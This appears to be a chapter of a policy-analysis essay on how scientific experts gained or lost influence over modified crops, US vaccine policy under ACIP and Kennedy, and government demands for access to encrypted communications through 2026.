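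Scientists lost the dispute over labeling. The FDA had long held that modified food needed no special label because it did not differ from other food in any way that mattered for safety, but Congress required disclosure anyway. The agencies kept control of approvals, however, and the disclosure law barred officials from treating a reviewed food as less safe merely because it is modified.

Robert F. Kennedy Jr. has not turned Republican leaders against modified crops. Before he became health secretary, he campaigned against the crops and worked on lawsuits against Monsanto, whose weedkiller glyphosate many of them are designed to survive. In May 2025 a commission he chaired raised concerns about pesticides. Farm groups and Republicans from farming states protested, and the commission's strategy that September proposed no new limits on them. In February 2026 President Trump ordered measures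 to increase glyphosate production, and Kennedy publicly supported him, which angered many of Kennedy's followers. Kennedy's movement has given distrust of modified food a larger following on the right, which, if anything, makes opinion on the issue less divided by party.

The agencies now face pressure from the other direction too. NSCEB (2026), a commission on biotechnology and national security that Congress created, called American oversight fragmented. It complained that reviews often depend on how a product was made rather than on its risk, the opposite of what the 1986 framework promised, and asked Congress to act.

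### Gene editing and the new European law

Europe has partly reversed course on gene editing, a newer group of techniques with which breeders can change a plant's own DNA at a chosen place without adding genes from an unrelated species. In July 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that the 2001 directive covered gene-edited plants. The EU's chief scientific advisers called for a change in the law that November, and many research institutes did the same. In early 2024 more than thirty Nobel laureates signed an open letter urging the European Parliament to support a reform.

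The European Commission proposed a new law on gene-edited plants in July 2023, and the Parliament and the member states adopted it on 17 June 2026. It entered into force on 16 July 2026 but applies only from 17 July 2028, so the old rules cover these plants until then.

Under the new law, plants with a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced go into category 1 and are exempt from most of the rules on modified organisms. Plants with more extensive changes go into category 2. They still need a risk assessment, an authorisation and labels, and governments can ban their cultivation. Breeders must label bags of category 1 seed, but the food needs no label. The European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) lists herbicide tolerance and production of a known insecticide as traits that exclude a plant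 from category 1, however small the change. Organic farmers may not use plants from either category.

The scientists' campaign probably helped, mainly by supplying the distinction on which the law rests. It is hard to justify different rules for a plant that breeders could have obtained by older methods. But scientists had been saying for two decades that the older modified crops were safe, with very little effect. This time they had farmers on their side. The Parliament's lead negotiator said that farmers had long been calling for these tools, according to Agriland's *Rules on new genomic techniques adopted by European Parliament*, and the main European farm lobby welcomed the vote. The Commission stressed competitiveness. Member states repeatedly failed to agree on a position until March 2025. They argued less about safety than about patents, which small breeders feared would give a few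 companies control of seeds.

The result also differs from what many scientists wanted. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, a review by the European scientists Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2026), lists the excluded traits and the organic ban among the remaining limits, and notes that edited farm animals and microorganisms still have no regulatory route of their own. A molecular biologist has no reason to treat a herbicide-tolerant plant differently if the edit is equally small, but an ecologist does, as the British field trials showed.

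Party lines are also more visible than they were in 1997. The Parliament first voted on the proposal in February 2024, passing it by 307 to 263. Most centre-right members supported it, Greens opposed it and Socialists split. Opponents haven't accepted the outcome, and a statement carried by EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) accused the Parliament of having "failed to protect farmers, consumers and breeders". The Commission has until July 2028 to write the detailed rules for proving that a plant belongs in category 1.

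## Vaccines: an expert system that lasted decades and was then taken over

European opponents of modified crops could rely on governments that voted on every approval, but for about sixty years American opponents of vaccines had no comparable way to block a recommendation. The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), the CDC's panel of outside experts, kept control of vaccine policy through several public scares. It lost that control in 2025, after the president put one of the committee's best-known critics in charge of the health department.

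### From a committee vote to a free vaccine

Before 1964 the government called together a new group of advisers whenever it faced a question about vaccines. IDSA Reporter attributes the switch to a permanent committee to the growing number of vaccines and complexity of vaccine policy. A working group might study one vaccine for a year or more before the full committee voted. The CDC's director could reject the result but nearly always adopted it.

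ACIP's votes were formally only advice, but Congress passed laws that let them commit insurers and the government to large costs. Measles outbreaks between 1989 and 1991 killed more than a hundred people and hit poor, unvaccinated young children hardest. In response, Congress created the Vaccines for Children programme in 1993 and let ACIP choose which vaccines it covers. The programme now buys vaccines for about half of American children. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 required private insurers to cover the vaccines that ACIP recommends, at no cost to patients. Congress also tied Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, and veterans' benefits to ACIP's recommendations, as the US District Court for the District of Massachusetts (2026) explained in the main lawsuit over the committee.

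States, not the federal government, decide which vaccines a child needs to attend school, as KFF, a health policy research organisation, notes in *The New Federal Vaccine Schedule for Children* (2026). Every state had a school vaccination law by about 1980, and most states let parents claim a religious or personal exemption. Some states refer to ACIP's list in their own rules, and others use it as a starting point. This division of work protected both legislators and ACIP's members from blame, because a legislator who voted for a new requirement could point to ACIP, and ACIP's members could truthfully say that they had not required anything.

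Parents usually heard about a new vaccine from a paediatrician who was following the schedule. The CDC's schedule matched that of the American Academy of Pediatrics until recently, according to the Georgetown University Center for Children and Families' *HHS Announces Changes to Recommended Vaccine Schedule for Children* (2026), so doctors had no reason to mention who had chosen it. In July 2025, IHPL (2025), a health policy institute at Loma Linda University, wrote that the public had known little about the committee until recently.

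ACIP could also correct itself quietly. In 1998 it recommended the first vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants. By the following summer, doctors had reported 15 cases of a dangerous bowel obstruction among vaccinated babies. The CDC suspended the vaccine's use, the committee withdrew its recommendation in October 1999, and the manufacturer stopped selling it. Doctors began using safer replacements in 2006.

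Vaccines did get plenty of hostile attention in those years. In 1998 the British doctor Andrew Wakefield published a paper in *The Lancet* linking the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism. The journal retracted it in 2010. Dan Burton, a Republican congressman from Indiana whose grandson is autistic, held several hearings on vaccines and autism. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., then a Democrat and an environmental lawyer, wrote in 2005 that officials had hidden the dangers of thimerosal, a preservative containing mercury. Large studies found no link between autism and either the vaccine or thimerosal.

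Baumgartner and Jones's theory suggests that a hostile image like this should have let outsiders break ACIP's control. The critics published books and got hearings and television time, but they had no venue with authority over the schedule. Health secretaries of both parties kept appointing conventional experts, and more than 90 percent of young children still got the measles vaccine.

### Two vaccines against sexually transmitted viruses

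Dan Kahan compares the vaccines for hepatitis B and human papillomavirus (HPV) to argue that the way a vaccine reaches the public can determine whether it becomes controversial. Hepatitis B can cause liver cancer, and HPV causes nearly all cervical cancer. Both viruses spread through sex, so parents could have objected to either vaccine on the same moral grounds.

ACIP recommended hepatitis B vaccination for all infants in 1991, after a decade of vaccinating only high-risk groups had done little to reduce infections. Over the following years, most states added the vaccine to their school or day-care requirements. By the time the dispute over HPV began, more than 90 percent of young children were getting it.

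In December 2005, the drug company Merck asked the FDA to approve its HPV vaccine, Gardasil. The agency reviewed the application quickly and approved the vaccine in June 2006, but only for girls and women aged 9 to 26, because Merck had not finished its trials in males. Three weeks later, ACIP recommended it for all girls aged 11 or 12. Merck, which had a competitor close behind, was already lobbying state legislatures to require the vaccine for school.

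In February 2007 Rick Perry, the Republican governor of Texas, ordered that girls entering sixth grade get the HPV vaccine. Reporters soon pointed out that his former chief of staff was a lobbyist for Merck, the vaccine's maker. Merck stopped lobbying for mandates that February. Religious conservatives objected that the order interfered with parents, other critics objected to Merck's role, and the Republican-controlled legislature overturned it. About two dozen states considered a requirement that year, but only Virginia and the District of Columbia adopted one, both with easy ways to opt out.

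Vaccine experts did not lead the campaign for school HPV vaccine mandates. Jon Abramson, ACIP's chair at the time, opposed the mandates because children don't catch HPV through classroom contact.

Kahan blames Merck's haste for making the HPV vaccine a political issue. Insurers and the Vaccines for Children programme would have paid for the vaccine without mandates. If the company had waited for approval for both sexes and not pushed for state mandates, he argues, parents would have heard about HPV from their doctors, as they had with hepatitis B. Instead, many heard about it from political news. His experiment on HPV messages fits the idea that people judge a vaccine partly by who is arguing for it.

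A comparison of two vaccines can't prove this, because they differ in other ways. Doctors give the hepatitis B vaccine to babies, but the HPV vaccine to children near puberty, when parents are much more likely to think about sex. Hepatitis B also spreads through blood, including between young children in the same household, which gave schools a better reason to require the vaccine. The news media had also changed between the two vaccines, since there was little cable news and no widespread internet in 1991. The hepatitis B vaccine still drew some controversy, and a House subcommittee held a hearing on its safety in 1999.

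Britain's experience supports only part of Kahan's explanation. From 2008 British schools offered the HPV vaccine to girls alone, and more than 80 percent took it, so approval for one sex was not enough to cause a revolt. Britain had no mandates and no company lobbying legislatures for them, so mandates and lobbying are the more likely causes of the American dispute.

The dispute probably reduced vaccination, but it's hard to say by how much. In 2012, about 54 percent of American girls aged 13 to 17 had received at least one dose of the HPV vaccine, while about 85 percent of teenagers had received a tetanus and whooping cough booster that ACIP had recommended for the same age group at about the same time. But many states required the booster, and many doctors recommended the HPV vaccine less firmly. By 2024, 78 percent of teenagers had received at least one dose of the HPV vaccine. The dispute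 did no lasting harm to ACIP, which extended the recommendation to boys in 2011.

### Covid-19 and the experts who became famous

The first Trump administration paid for much of the development of the Covid-19 vaccines, and the FDA authorised the first two in December 2020. ACIP had to decide who should get them first. In November, CDC staff had shown the committee models in which vaccinating people over 65 before essential workers prevented slightly more deaths. The staff still favoured vaccinating the workers first, partly because older Americans were more likely to be white. After strong criticism, the committee compromised and gave people aged 75 and over the same priority as frontline workers.

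Biden's officials also sometimes acted before the committee or against its advice. In August 2021 the White House announced that booster shots would begin on 20 September, before either the FDA or ACIP had finished its review. ACIP voted 9–6 against boosters for people whose jobs put them at risk, and CDC director Rochelle Walensky overruled it. Most public health specialists accepted her decision at the time, but it showed how easily a director could set a vote aside.

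Mandates did much more to bring vaccines into party conflict. In September 2021 Biden announced a rule requiring about 84 million workers at large companies to be vaccinated or tested weekly. Republican governors fought the rule and banned mandates in their own states, and the Supreme Court blocked Biden's rule in January 2022. Republican politicians mostly attacked the requirement rather than the vaccine, but their voters didn't always distinguish between the two. When Trump recommended the vaccine at a rally in Alabama in August 2021, some of his supporters booed.

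School closures had already damaged trust in the people who were now recommending vaccines. In June 2020 the American Academy of Pediatrics urged schools to aim to bring pupils back to their classrooms. In July Trump demanded that schools reopen and threatened their funding, and the Academy then issued a more cautious statement jointly with the teachers' unions. Several studies of school districts found that local voting patterns and union strength predicted reopening that autumn better than infection rates did. Many American schools stayed closed far longer than European ones.

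The public also came to associate the response with a few officials, above all Anthony Fauci, who led the government's infectious disease research institute. In December 2020 he told the *New York Times* that he had raised his public estimate of how many people needed immunity, partly because polls showed more people willing to be vaccinated. This is the best example for critics who accuse experts of passing off value judgements as science, because Fauci let his view of what people were ready to hear affect a number that the public took for a scientific estimate. Their case against ACIP's advice on essential workers is weaker, since the CDC's staff openly listed fairness among their reasons.

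*In Covid's Wake* (2025), by the Princeton political scientists Stephen Macedo and Frances Lee, argues that officials ignored earlier doubts about lockdowns, rarely weighed the costs of closing schools and businesses, and treated reasonable critics as dangerous. Francis Collins, who led the NIH during the pandemic, had conceded part of this in 2023, when he said that people in public health attach "infinite value" to saving a life and none to the disruption they cause.

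Defenders reply that officials had to act in early 2020 with little evidence while hospitals in some cities were running out of room. Advice that changes as evidence comes in can look dishonest even when it's not. Governors, mayors and school boards ordered the closures, which Fauci had no power to do. These arguments are good ones for the spring of 2020 but less convincing for closures that lasted into 2021. The experts were right about the main point on vaccines. Jacob Wallace and colleagues matched voter registrations to death records in Florida and Ohio and found that, once all adults could get vaccinated, the excess death rate was 43 percent higher among Republicans than among Democrats.

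Experts also disagreed among themselves. In October 2020 three scientists, including Jay Bhattacharya of Stanford and Martin Kulldorff, then at Harvard, wrote the Great Barrington Declaration, which proposed protecting the old and letting the young live normally. Many more public health scientists rejected the idea as impractical and dangerous, and Collins privately called for a quick and devastating rebuttal. Their faction lost the argument within the field, but five years later Bhattacharya and Kulldorff both held government positions with power over vaccine policy.

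### The replacement of the committee

Kennedy ran for president in 2023 as a Democrat and then as an independent. In August 2024 he withdrew and endorsed Trump, who later nominated him as health secretary. The Senate confirmed him in February 2025, 52 to 48. Every Democrat voted against him, as did one Republican, Mitch McConnell, who had polio as a child. Bill Cassidy, a Republican senator and doctor, supported him after receiving assurances that he would leave ACIP's recommendations alone.

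On 27 May 2025 Kennedy ordered the CDC to stop recommending Covid-19 vaccines for pregnant women and healthy children, without consulting ACIP. On 9 June he dismissed all 17 of its members.

The administration gave two reasons for replacing the committee. Kennedy (2025), in *RFK Jr.: HHS Moves to Restore Public Trust in Vaccines* in the *Wall Street Journal*, blamed conflicts of interest. In a statement carried by Good Morning America, he said he was putting public trust above "any specific pro- or anti-vaccine agenda". The second reason was political: his department, Health and Human Services (HHS), pointed out that Biden had appointed every member, 13 of them in 2024. BioWorld's *US HHS guts vaccine advisory committee* quotes the department's complaint that the new administration could not otherwise have chosen a majority until 2028.

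There is little evidence for the first reason. Genevieve Kanter and colleagues found that the share of ACIP members reporting a conflict of interest had fallen from about 43 percent in 2000 to 5 percent in 2024. The second reason is accurate about the dates, but ACIP's charter requires members with expertise in vaccines, and earlier presidents had not treated the panel as something their party needed to control.

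Kennedy announced his first new members two days later. The district court found that choosing a member had previously taken about two years, with an open call for candidates, letters of recommendation and a review by a steering committee. This time it had taken less than four months, including any early outreach. The court found that, even on a generous reading, only six of the fifteen members serving in early 2026 had meaningful experience with vaccines. The others included a psychiatrist, a transplant surgeon and a professor of operations management. Kennedy also removed representatives of medical societies from the working groups, calling them "special interest groups".

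The new committee made three changes in 2025 that the medical societies challenged in court. In June it voted against flu vaccines that contain thimerosal, the preservative Kennedy had written about twenty years earlier. In September it moved Covid-19 vaccines from routine use to "shared clinical decision-making", where each patient decides with a doctor instead of getting the vaccine by default. In December it voted 8–3 to leave the decision on the hepatitis B vaccine to parents when the mother tests negative for the virus, which ended the routine dose at birth for most babies.

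The administration then bypassed even its own committee. In December 2025 Trump ordered HHS to compare the childhood schedule with those of other rich countries. On 5 January 2026 Jim O'Neill, the CDC's acting director, cut the number of vaccines recommended for all children from 17 to 11. He acted on the advice of three officials outside the CDC, including Bhattacharya, by then director of the NIH. HHS's *CDC Acts on Presidential Memorandum to Update Childhood Immunization Schedule* (2026) described the change as the result of a comprehensive scientific assessment. HHS's *Fact Sheet* (2026) said that American insurers would still cover more vaccines for children than insurers in comparable countries do.

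Officials had discussed the schedule with their counterparts in Japan, Germany and Denmark. Geigner (2026), a critic who writes for the technology site Techdirt, relays a Danish official's objection that Denmark has free universal healthcare and a population that trusts its government. A country where nearly every pregnant woman is tested for hepatitis B and sees a doctor regularly can more safely skip the dose at birth. Comparing the countries is reasonable, but ACIP's usual procedure was designed to assess such differences, and O'Neill did not use it.

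### What the courts restored

In March 2026, Judge Brian Murphy blocked the new schedule, the three votes and 13 of the 15 appointments while the case continues. He held that Congress had written ACIP into so many laws that the CDC could not change the schedule without ACIP. Government lawyers argued that no court could review the CDC's advice at all. When Murphy asked whether this would still be true if the agency recommended catching measles, they said yes.

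Murphy cited the Supreme Court ruling that had stopped Biden's employer mandate. Both courts held that an agency may not break the law even for a good purpose. Murphy left Kennedy's original Covid-19 order alone because later changes had probably overtaken it. He also admitted that it was a close question whether the plaintiffs faced irreparable harm.

In *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule*, filed in the government's appeal over the appointments, Woodward and Zorn (2026) argued for the Justice Department that ACIP's votes bind nobody until the CDC's director adopts them, so the choice of members harms no one. They also warned that judges would end up vetting the members of advisory committees across the government. Their strongest point was that without a quorum, ACIP could not recommend any newly licensed vaccine, including a new flu vaccine that the FDA's advisers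 were about to consider. Raymond reported that at the October hearing, the appeals court's chief judge said Murphy had not explained why the law allowed him to block the appointees.

The administration has also tried to change the committee's job. In June 2026 the president ordered the CDC and ACIP to revise the childhood schedule and every agency to follow it. A new charter that month narrowed ACIP's role in recommending vaccines and put more emphasis on other ways to prevent disease. HHS is taking nominations for new members until 31 December, and the Infectious Diseases Society of America, one of the groups suing Kennedy, has encouraged qualified experts to apply.

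### Rival schedules

The experts who lost their place in the federal system kept making recommendations elsewhere. The American Academy of Pediatrics published its own schedule. The academy still recommends routine vaccination against flu, rotavirus, hepatitis A and B, and other diseases whose vaccines the January schedule downgraded, according to Consultant360, a news site for clinicians. The Vaccine Integrity Project at the University of Minnesota reviews the evidence and publishes its search methods so that others can check the results.

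The government responded by putting pressure on doctors and the Academy. The day the Academy first published its schedule, Kennedy warned on social media that doctors who departed from the CDC's list might lose the protection a 1986 law gives them against lawsuits over vaccine injuries. HHS later tried to end the Academy's federal grants. Bloomberg Law's *HHS Barred From Ending Pediatric Group's Funding for Now* (2026) reports that a judge blocked the cuts, finding that the department was probably punishing the Academy for its views.

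Medical societies can advise, but they can't decide which vaccines insurers must cover or pharmacists may give. State governments can decide some of this. In September 2025 California, Oregon, Washington and Hawaii formed an alliance to issue joint recommendations, and several northeastern states formed another. In October fifteen Democratic governors set up a third. Pennsylvania's pharmacy board voted to let pharmacists follow the medical societies' advice, and Massachusetts required insurers to cover the vaccines the state recommends. By early 2026 more than twenty states had said they would not rely on the CDC alone. Private insurers promised to keep covering everything ACIP had recommended before September 2025, but only until the end of 2026.

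Vaccine experts have therefore lost their power to set the national agenda but kept much of their influence over what doctors do. That influence now varies more across the country. Most of the governors who turned to medical societies are Democrats, while Florida's Republican officials announced in September 2025 that they wanted to end every school vaccine requirement. Courts have left the old federal schedule in force, but nobody can update it. Demetre Daskalakis, who resigned as the CDC's head of immunisation in August 2025, now tells doctors to check the agency's website against other sources.

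Party conflict explains more of this case than it does of nuclear power or modified crops. The committee had kept its role through more than twenty years of public attention and negative portrayals. Kennedy was able to take it over because the fights over Covid-19 had given his views a large following in one party, and because the law let a health secretary choose ACIP's members.

### Vaccination rates so far

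Vaccination rates were already falling before Kennedy took office. In the 2019–20 school year, 95.2 percent of kindergarten children had received the measles vaccine. By 2024–25, 92.5 percent had, and a record 3.6 percent had an exemption from at least one vaccine. About 95 percent of a community must be immune to stop measles from spreading. The United States recorded more than 2,000 cases in 2025, the most in over thirty years, and outbreaks continued in 2026.

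The record for hepatitis B is similar. In the records of more than 12 million newborns, the share vaccinated soon after birth fell from about 83 percent in early 2023 to about 73 percent in August 2025, four months before the committee voted to end the routine dose. The vote can't have caused that decline, but years of public argument about vaccines, in which Kennedy had been one of the loudest voices, may have. Schools report coverage mainly when children start kindergarten, so babies born while the new advice was in force will not appear in those figures until about 2030.

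## Encryption: experts who kept their influence without owning the agenda

Cryptographers outside government never had a committee like ACIP, so a hostile official had nothing to take over. Police forces, intelligence agencies and sympathetic politicians have usually decided when encryption becomes a political question. Since the 1990s they have repeatedly asked how investigators can read encrypted messages, and independent experts have answered each time that nobody knows how to allow this safely. Each time, the US government has given up, then asked again a few years later.

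Encryption scrambles data with a key, a long secret number, so that anyone without the key sees only gibberish. Most people notice it only as the small padlock in a web browser, as the cryptographer Eli Ben-Sasson points out in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?* (2026). Many messaging services now use end-to-end encryption, in which only the sender's and recipient's devices hold the keys. A company that receives a warrant for such messages can hand over only gibberish. Governments have therefore proposed storing spare copies of keys, requiring companies to keep the ability to unscramble data, and installing software that inspects messages on the phone before they are encrypted.

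There are precedents for the experts' fear that criminals and spies would use access built for law enforcement. In 2004 and 2005 intruders secretly switched on the wiretapping functions in Vodafone's Greek network and listened to about a hundred phones, including the prime minister's. In 2024 American officials disclosed that Chinese hackers had broken into several telephone companies and reached systems that handle court-ordered wiretaps. Federal officials, including one from the FBI, then advised Americans to use encrypted messaging.

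Governments reply that safe access depends on effort and law. James Comey, FBI director from 2013 to 2017, thought the technology companies had not really tried. A British government spokesperson, quoted in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026), argued that a judge can already authorise a search of a criminal's home, parcel or car, and that "the online world is no different".

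Companies already guard a comparable secret, the key they use to sign software updates. A thief who got it could take over millions of phones. Cryptographers answer that companies use signing keys rarely and under tight control, but would need an access key every day, for thousands of police forces under many countries' laws. This argument is strong, but it depends on a judgement about how people and institutions behave, so it is less certain than a mathematical proof.

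### The National Security Agency and the universities

In 1975 the National Bureau of Standards, which set technical standards for the federal government, published a draft cipher called the Data Encryption Standard. IBM had designed it with advice from the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. Its 56-bit key allowed about 72 quadrillion possibilities. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford calculated that a $20 million machine could try them all in less than a day, and asked for a longer key. The Bureau adopted the cipher in 1977 without lengthening the key.

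Critics also wrongly suspected that the NSA had hidden a weakness in the cipher's internal tables. Around 1990 two Israeli researchers published a powerful method of attack and found the cipher unusually resistant to it. IBM's designers had known of the method in the 1970s but kept quiet after talking to the NSA. Diffie and Hellman were right, however, that the key was too short. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a key in 56 hours.

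The NSA was also worried about what academics were publishing. In 1976 Diffie and Hellman described public-key cryptography, which lets two strangers agree on a secret key over an open line. In July 1977 an NSA employee warned the professional society for electrical engineers that papers and conferences on cryptography could violate arms export rules. That autumn, on the advice of Stanford's lawyers, Hellman presented his students' papers himself. The following year the government put a secrecy order on a Wisconsin professor's patent application, then lifted it after his university protested.

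In the early 1980s, academics and the NSA agreed that researchers could voluntarily send papers to the agency before publication. The agency could request changes but not require them. Academics had failed to change the government's cipher, but they had established that people outside the government could study codes and publish what they found, and most of their later influence depended on this.

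### The Clipper chip and the end of export controls

In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, an NSA design for encrypting telephone calls. The government would hold a copy of each chip's key, split between two agencies, and investigators with legal authority could obtain both halves. Before each call, the chip sent a block of data containing the key for that call, in a form that only the government could read. The receiving chip would not work unless the block carried a valid checksum, a short number used to check that the data was genuine.

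Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, noticed in 1994 that the Clipper chip's checksum was only 16 bits long, so it had 65,536 possible values. A user could try random blocks until the chip accepted one, which took about 42 minutes on average with Blaze's equipment. The user could then use the chip's strong cipher with a block that was useless to the government. The delay made the trick clumsy for phone calls but tolerable for email and stored files.

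The flaw Blaze found was embarrassing partly because it meant investigators could not rely on Clipper to let them listen to calls, which was its only advantage over ordinary encryption. He did not show that criminals could listen, which was the experts' main fear. The story reached the front page of the *New York Times*, but civil liberties groups and much of the computer industry already opposed the chip, and few people wanted to buy a phone that the government could tap. Vice President Gore signalled a retreat that July. Blaze probably hastened the end of a proposal that was already in trouble.

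Congress had asked the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, to study the whole subject, and the resulting 1996 report is the nearest the field has come to a formal expert assessment. Thirteen of the sixteen committee members had security clearances and received secret briefings, and they included a former attorney general and a former deputy director of the NSA. The committee concluded that the country could debate encryption policy properly without secret information, that the benefits of wider encryption outweighed the harm, and that no law should ban any form of it inside the United States. It differed from the academics in wanting the government to relax export controls gradually and to try out stored keys for its own purposes.

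The export controls treated strong encryption much like weapons. American companies could usually export only software with 40-bit keys, and in 1997 a graduate student at Berkeley took three and a half hours to crack a message encrypted with one. Academics had complained about the controls since the 1970s, and by the late 1990s software companies did too, because foreign competitors could sell stronger products. A 1999 count found 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States.

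In 1997 one House committee approved an FBI-backed requirement for police access to domestic encryption, and another rejected a similar amendment by 35 votes to 16. By 1999 more than 250 members, a majority of the House, had sponsored a bill by the Republican Bob Goodlatte and the Democrat Zoe Lofgren to lift most export controls on encryption. That September the administration announced it would relax the rules, and most controls on commercial products ended in January 2000.

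### *Keys Under Doormats* and the locked iPhone

Governments raised the question of police access again after Apple and Google announced in 2014 that new phones would encrypt their contents by default. In July 2015, fifteen specialists, including Diffie and Blaze, published *Keys Under Doormats*. They argued that police access would prevent services from deleting each key after use, a practice that limits the damage from a break-in. It would also make systems more complex, giving attackers more to exploit. They warned that a store of keys would attract the world's best-resourced hackers.

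They also asked whether Chinese police would get access to messages if American police could demand it, and who would decide. No government had answered these questions. Later that month Mike McConnell, who had run the NSA when it developed Clipper, co-wrote an article saying that widespread encryption served national security better than giving the police a way in. In October the Obama administration decided not to ask Congress for a law.

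Two months later a married couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, and the FBI recovered a locked iPhone that one of them had used. In February 2016 a judge ordered Apple to write software that would disable the phone's protection against repeated passcode guesses. Apple refused, arguing that other courts would demand the same software for other phones. Poll results varied with the wording of the question. In March, the day before a hearing, the government said someone outside the FBI might have found a way in, and a week later it dropped the case.

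The Justice Department's inspector general later found that FBI staff had not fully explored their options before going to court. In 2018, the bureau admitted that it had greatly overstated how many phones it could not open. These failures weakened the claim that investigators had no alternative, but cryptographers had not disproved the FBI's need for evidence. The dispute between Apple and the FBI ended without a ruling on whether a court could force a company to weaken its product.

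### Why the proposals kept failing

Independent experts agreed almost unanimously, which made it hard for officials to find a credible specialist who would vouch for a particular design. But cryptographers largely agreed that the key in the 1977 Data Encryption Standard was too short, and the government kept it for two decades. Most also opposed Australia's 2018 law on access to encrypted communications, which passed anyway. Agreement seems to have helped mainly when someone in power already wanted a reason to refuse.

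Those people came from both parties. Clipper began under a Republican administration and a Democratic one adopted it, so supporters of access could not count on either party. In 2016 Senators Richard Burr, a Republican, and Dianne Feinstein, a Democrat, drafted a bill requiring companies to unscramble data on a court's order, but they never formally introduced it. Ron Wyden, a Democrat, had promised to block it. Cross-party opposition was especially useful because the law already allowed strong encryption, so opponents only had to prevent new legislation. Export controls were already in force, so opponents had to get them changed, and those restrictions lasted much longer.

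Commercial interest best explains why export controls fell when they did. The academics' arguments had changed little since the 1970s, while the software industry had grown enormously. But companies' interests do not always match those of cryptographers. Apple fought the FBI in court, but it lets a local company run iCloud in mainland China (*UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice*, 2026). That company stores customers' photos and documents inside the country.

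Congress could not keep strong encryption from serious criminals, because the code was already public. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread around the world. Customs officials investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. By then MIT Press had also printed the source code as a book, which the export rules did not cover.

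Most people, though, use whatever encryption their phone offers. After WhatsApp finished turning on end-to-end encryption for a billion users in April 2016, a government that wanted access had to take away something those users already had, which is politically harder than preventing a new product. This protection is still less permanent than a published program, which nobody can recall, because a company can reverse its decision.

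Demonstrated flaws were persuasive because nobody had to trust the person who found them. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post by the cryptographer Matthew Green, explains that a complete break is very easy to verify, because its discoverer can share the code and anyone can check that it recovers the keys. Blaze's attack and the 1998 machine both had this advantage. Apple faced a similar demonstration in 2021, after it announced software that would check photos for known images of child abuse before they reached iCloud. Within two weeks, programmers had extracted the matching software from iPhones and produced different images that it treated as identical. Apple said that the version was not final and that it had further safeguards, but it abandoned the plan in 2022.

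Cryptographers can only find flaws in a specific design, however. After Clipper, governments mostly stopped publishing designs and instead asked companies to come up with one. Whether or not officials intended it, this left cryptographers without a design to examine.

In 2018 Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, senior technical officials at Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, suggested that a service could silently add an investigator to a conversation without changing the encryption itself. Critics replied that the service would have to deceive its users about who was in the conversation, which would undermine trust in all of its security. Both sides understood the system well and disagreed mostly about whether that deception was acceptable.

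### Where experts had less influence

Australia's parliament passed its encryption access law in December 2018, on the last sitting day of the year, after the Labor opposition dropped its amendments. The year before, Prime Minister Malcolm Turnbull had dismissed a question about mathematics by saying that "the only law that applies in Australia is the law of Australia". The law lets officials order a company to build a new way to help them, but forbids orders that would create a "systemic weakness". That limit reflects the experts' central objection, though critics thought the definition too vague. In the law's first years, police agencies reported making only voluntary requests for help.

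Britain has gone further. The Investigatory Powers Act of 2016 lets ministers secretly order a company to maintain the ability to provide data. Apple received such an order, called a technical capability notice, about Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that keeps the keys to most iCloud data only on the user's devices. Apple did not build a way into the encrypted data, but in February 2025 it stopped offering the setting in Britain.

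The cryptographers had no design to attack because the order was secret. For almost two years, British officials refused to confirm that it existed. On 19 November 2026 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears certain national security cases, ruled that the government had not shown that confirming the order's existence would harm national security. The tribunal did not publish the order or decide whether it was lawful, a question it expects to hear in the first half of 2027.

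American politicians may have done more than experts to limit the order. President Trump compared it to something one hears about in China, and the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, ordered a legal review. Britain reportedly withdrew the order and issued another that applied only to British users. This fits the view that experts need powerful allies, though because of the secrecy we cannot know what advice ministers received.

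India has tried to make messaging services identify who first sent a message, and WhatsApp told a Delhi court in 2024 that it would leave the country rather than break its encryption. Russia demanded Telegram's encryption keys, blocked the service in 2018 when it refused, and lifted the block in 2020 after it had disrupted many unrelated websites. In 2025 Russia began restricting calls on Telegram and WhatsApp while promoting a state-backed rival. A government that controls its networks and doesn't fear voters or courts can wear down encrypted services without answering cryptographers' objections.

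The experts have done better in the European Union. In 2022 the European Commission proposed letting courts or authorities order services to scan messages, including encrypted ones, for child abuse material. Hundreds of scientists signed letters against it, arguing that scanning on the phone would defeat the purpose of encryption, and that with billions of messages a day even a small error rate would expose many innocent people to suspicion. As with modified crops, supporters needed a qualified majority of governments. Germany refused its support in October 2025, and the following month the governments agreed on a text without compulsory scanning.

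Talks with the European Parliament continue. At the end of September, negotiators again failed to agree on scanning private chats (Rudl, *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*, 2026). Two months later, they had provisionally excluded end-to-end encrypted content but were still arguing over how far companies may scan other messages voluntarily, which temporary rules allow until April 2028 (*Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control*, 2026). Child protection is the strongest argument in Europe for access to encrypted messages, so the exclusion is a considerable success for the experts if it survives.

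### The NSA and the artificial intelligence companies

In December 2026 the NSA again raised the question of who may look for weaknesses in codes and publish them, as it had in the 1970s. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that since the summer at least three AI companies had been telling the government that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. On 2 December the NSA urged an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Within days, newspapers reported that it had asked the companies to pause their research.

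The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters report, cites two unnamed sources who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused such work. Anthropic reportedly paused in October and Google in November. VandeHei was less sure that every company had complied. The sources also said that the NSA was considering security clearances for sensitive work, limits on what commercial customers could do, and a requirement that companies show it significant findings first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal rules.

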